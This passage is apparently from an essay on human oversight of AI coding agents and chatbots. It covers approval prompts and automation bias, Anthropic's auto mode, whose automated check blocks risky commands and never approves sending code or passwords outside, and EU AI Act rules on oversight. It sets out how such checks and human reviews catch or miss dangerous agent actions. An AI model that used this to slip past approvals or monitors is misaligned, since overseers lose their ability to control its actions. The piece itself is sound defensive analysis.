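Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from disagreements unrelated to safety, but users are at least reading the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares ways of asking for approval and finds that prompts for individual commands seldom include the most informative displays, such as previews of changes. Most of these prompts show only one line of raw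 code. A prompt such as "This will delete 214 files, 12 of which have no backup" would give even a hurried user something to react to.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who looked at previews of code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them. The previews may have helped, or careful people may be more inclined to open them.

A prompt can also direct attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was seriously wrong in three. Half the doctors saw a reminder of ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, but the confidence interval ran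 from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small. It also depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

For coding agents, Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, an automated check lets safe actions proceed without a prompt and blocks risky ones. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. The human testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Anthropic published these results to justify its own product, and the testers were not working on projects they cared about, but these facts don't easily explain such a large gap between the testers' 14% and the check's 89%.

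The check also includes something close to a minimum safeguard. Auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the mode or run the command personally. This protects users who have stopped reading and barely inconveniences careful ones, because such actions are rare. It doesn't protect someone who works with every check switched off, so an employer that wants the minimum to apply to all staff has to remove that option. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would work better if they had little else to review.

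### What the EU's AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act applies the idea of foreseeable misuse to AI. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it, to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must evaluate the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The provider must also consider how much knowledge, experience and training it can expect the organisations using the system to have.

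If the instructions require a person to review every recommendation, then accepting recommendations unread looks like foreseeable misuse. Given the studies above, a provider would find it hard to argue that it could not have expected this. The Act doesn't specify what share of users must behave this way before the provider has to act.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not achieve much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of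 more incidents and approve more, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. To show that oversight of its system is effective, a provider would do better to report how many planted errors typical users and the worst tenth of users each catch.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules shortly before the first of them were due to take effect in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Most coding agents and lawyers' chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act,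 so their providers won't have these duties even then.

### Where the parallel fails

A camera can check that a driver is looking at the road, but no sensor can check that someone has understood a contract, and the available substitutes are poor. Yazan and colleagues made everyone wait ten seconds and then state which answer the chatbot had chosen, yet 63 people still consulted no ordinary source. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers, although consulting another AI tool did. An employer that rewarded staff for opening sources could therefore get many more page views without reducing mistakes. It learns more by asking staff for something that requires understanding, such as a sentence explaining what a command will change, though a careless user can have an AI write that too.

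Attention is also a smaller part of reviewing AI output than of supervising a driver-assistance system. Nearly every licensed driver who looks at a stopped lorry recognises it, but a reviewer can read a faulty diagnosis carefully and still miss the error. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online performed on a task about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, the over-reliance score was 0.66 for tutors and 0.76 for the others, so knowledge helped only modestly. A company therefore needs to match reviewers to subjects as well as watch for inattention, because someone who reviews tax advice very well may be the least reliable reviewer of code.

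In other ways, the employer has an easier task than the carmaker. A car has to respond to a lorry immediately, with whoever is in the driver's seat, whereas a legal brief can usually wait until a colleague has read it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer who can see that the first has approved may assume that the checking is done.

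Many mistakes can also be undone. A programmer can have an agent work on a copy of the code and discard the result, but a driver can't undo a collision. Developers seem to value reversibility. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would persuade them to give agents more independence, more than half of the answers were requests for limited, visible or reversible actions. An employer that keeps backups and confines the agent to a copy can let even its least careful staff approve most actions, and reserve the second reviewer for those a backup can't undo, such as publishing customer records or sending a payment.
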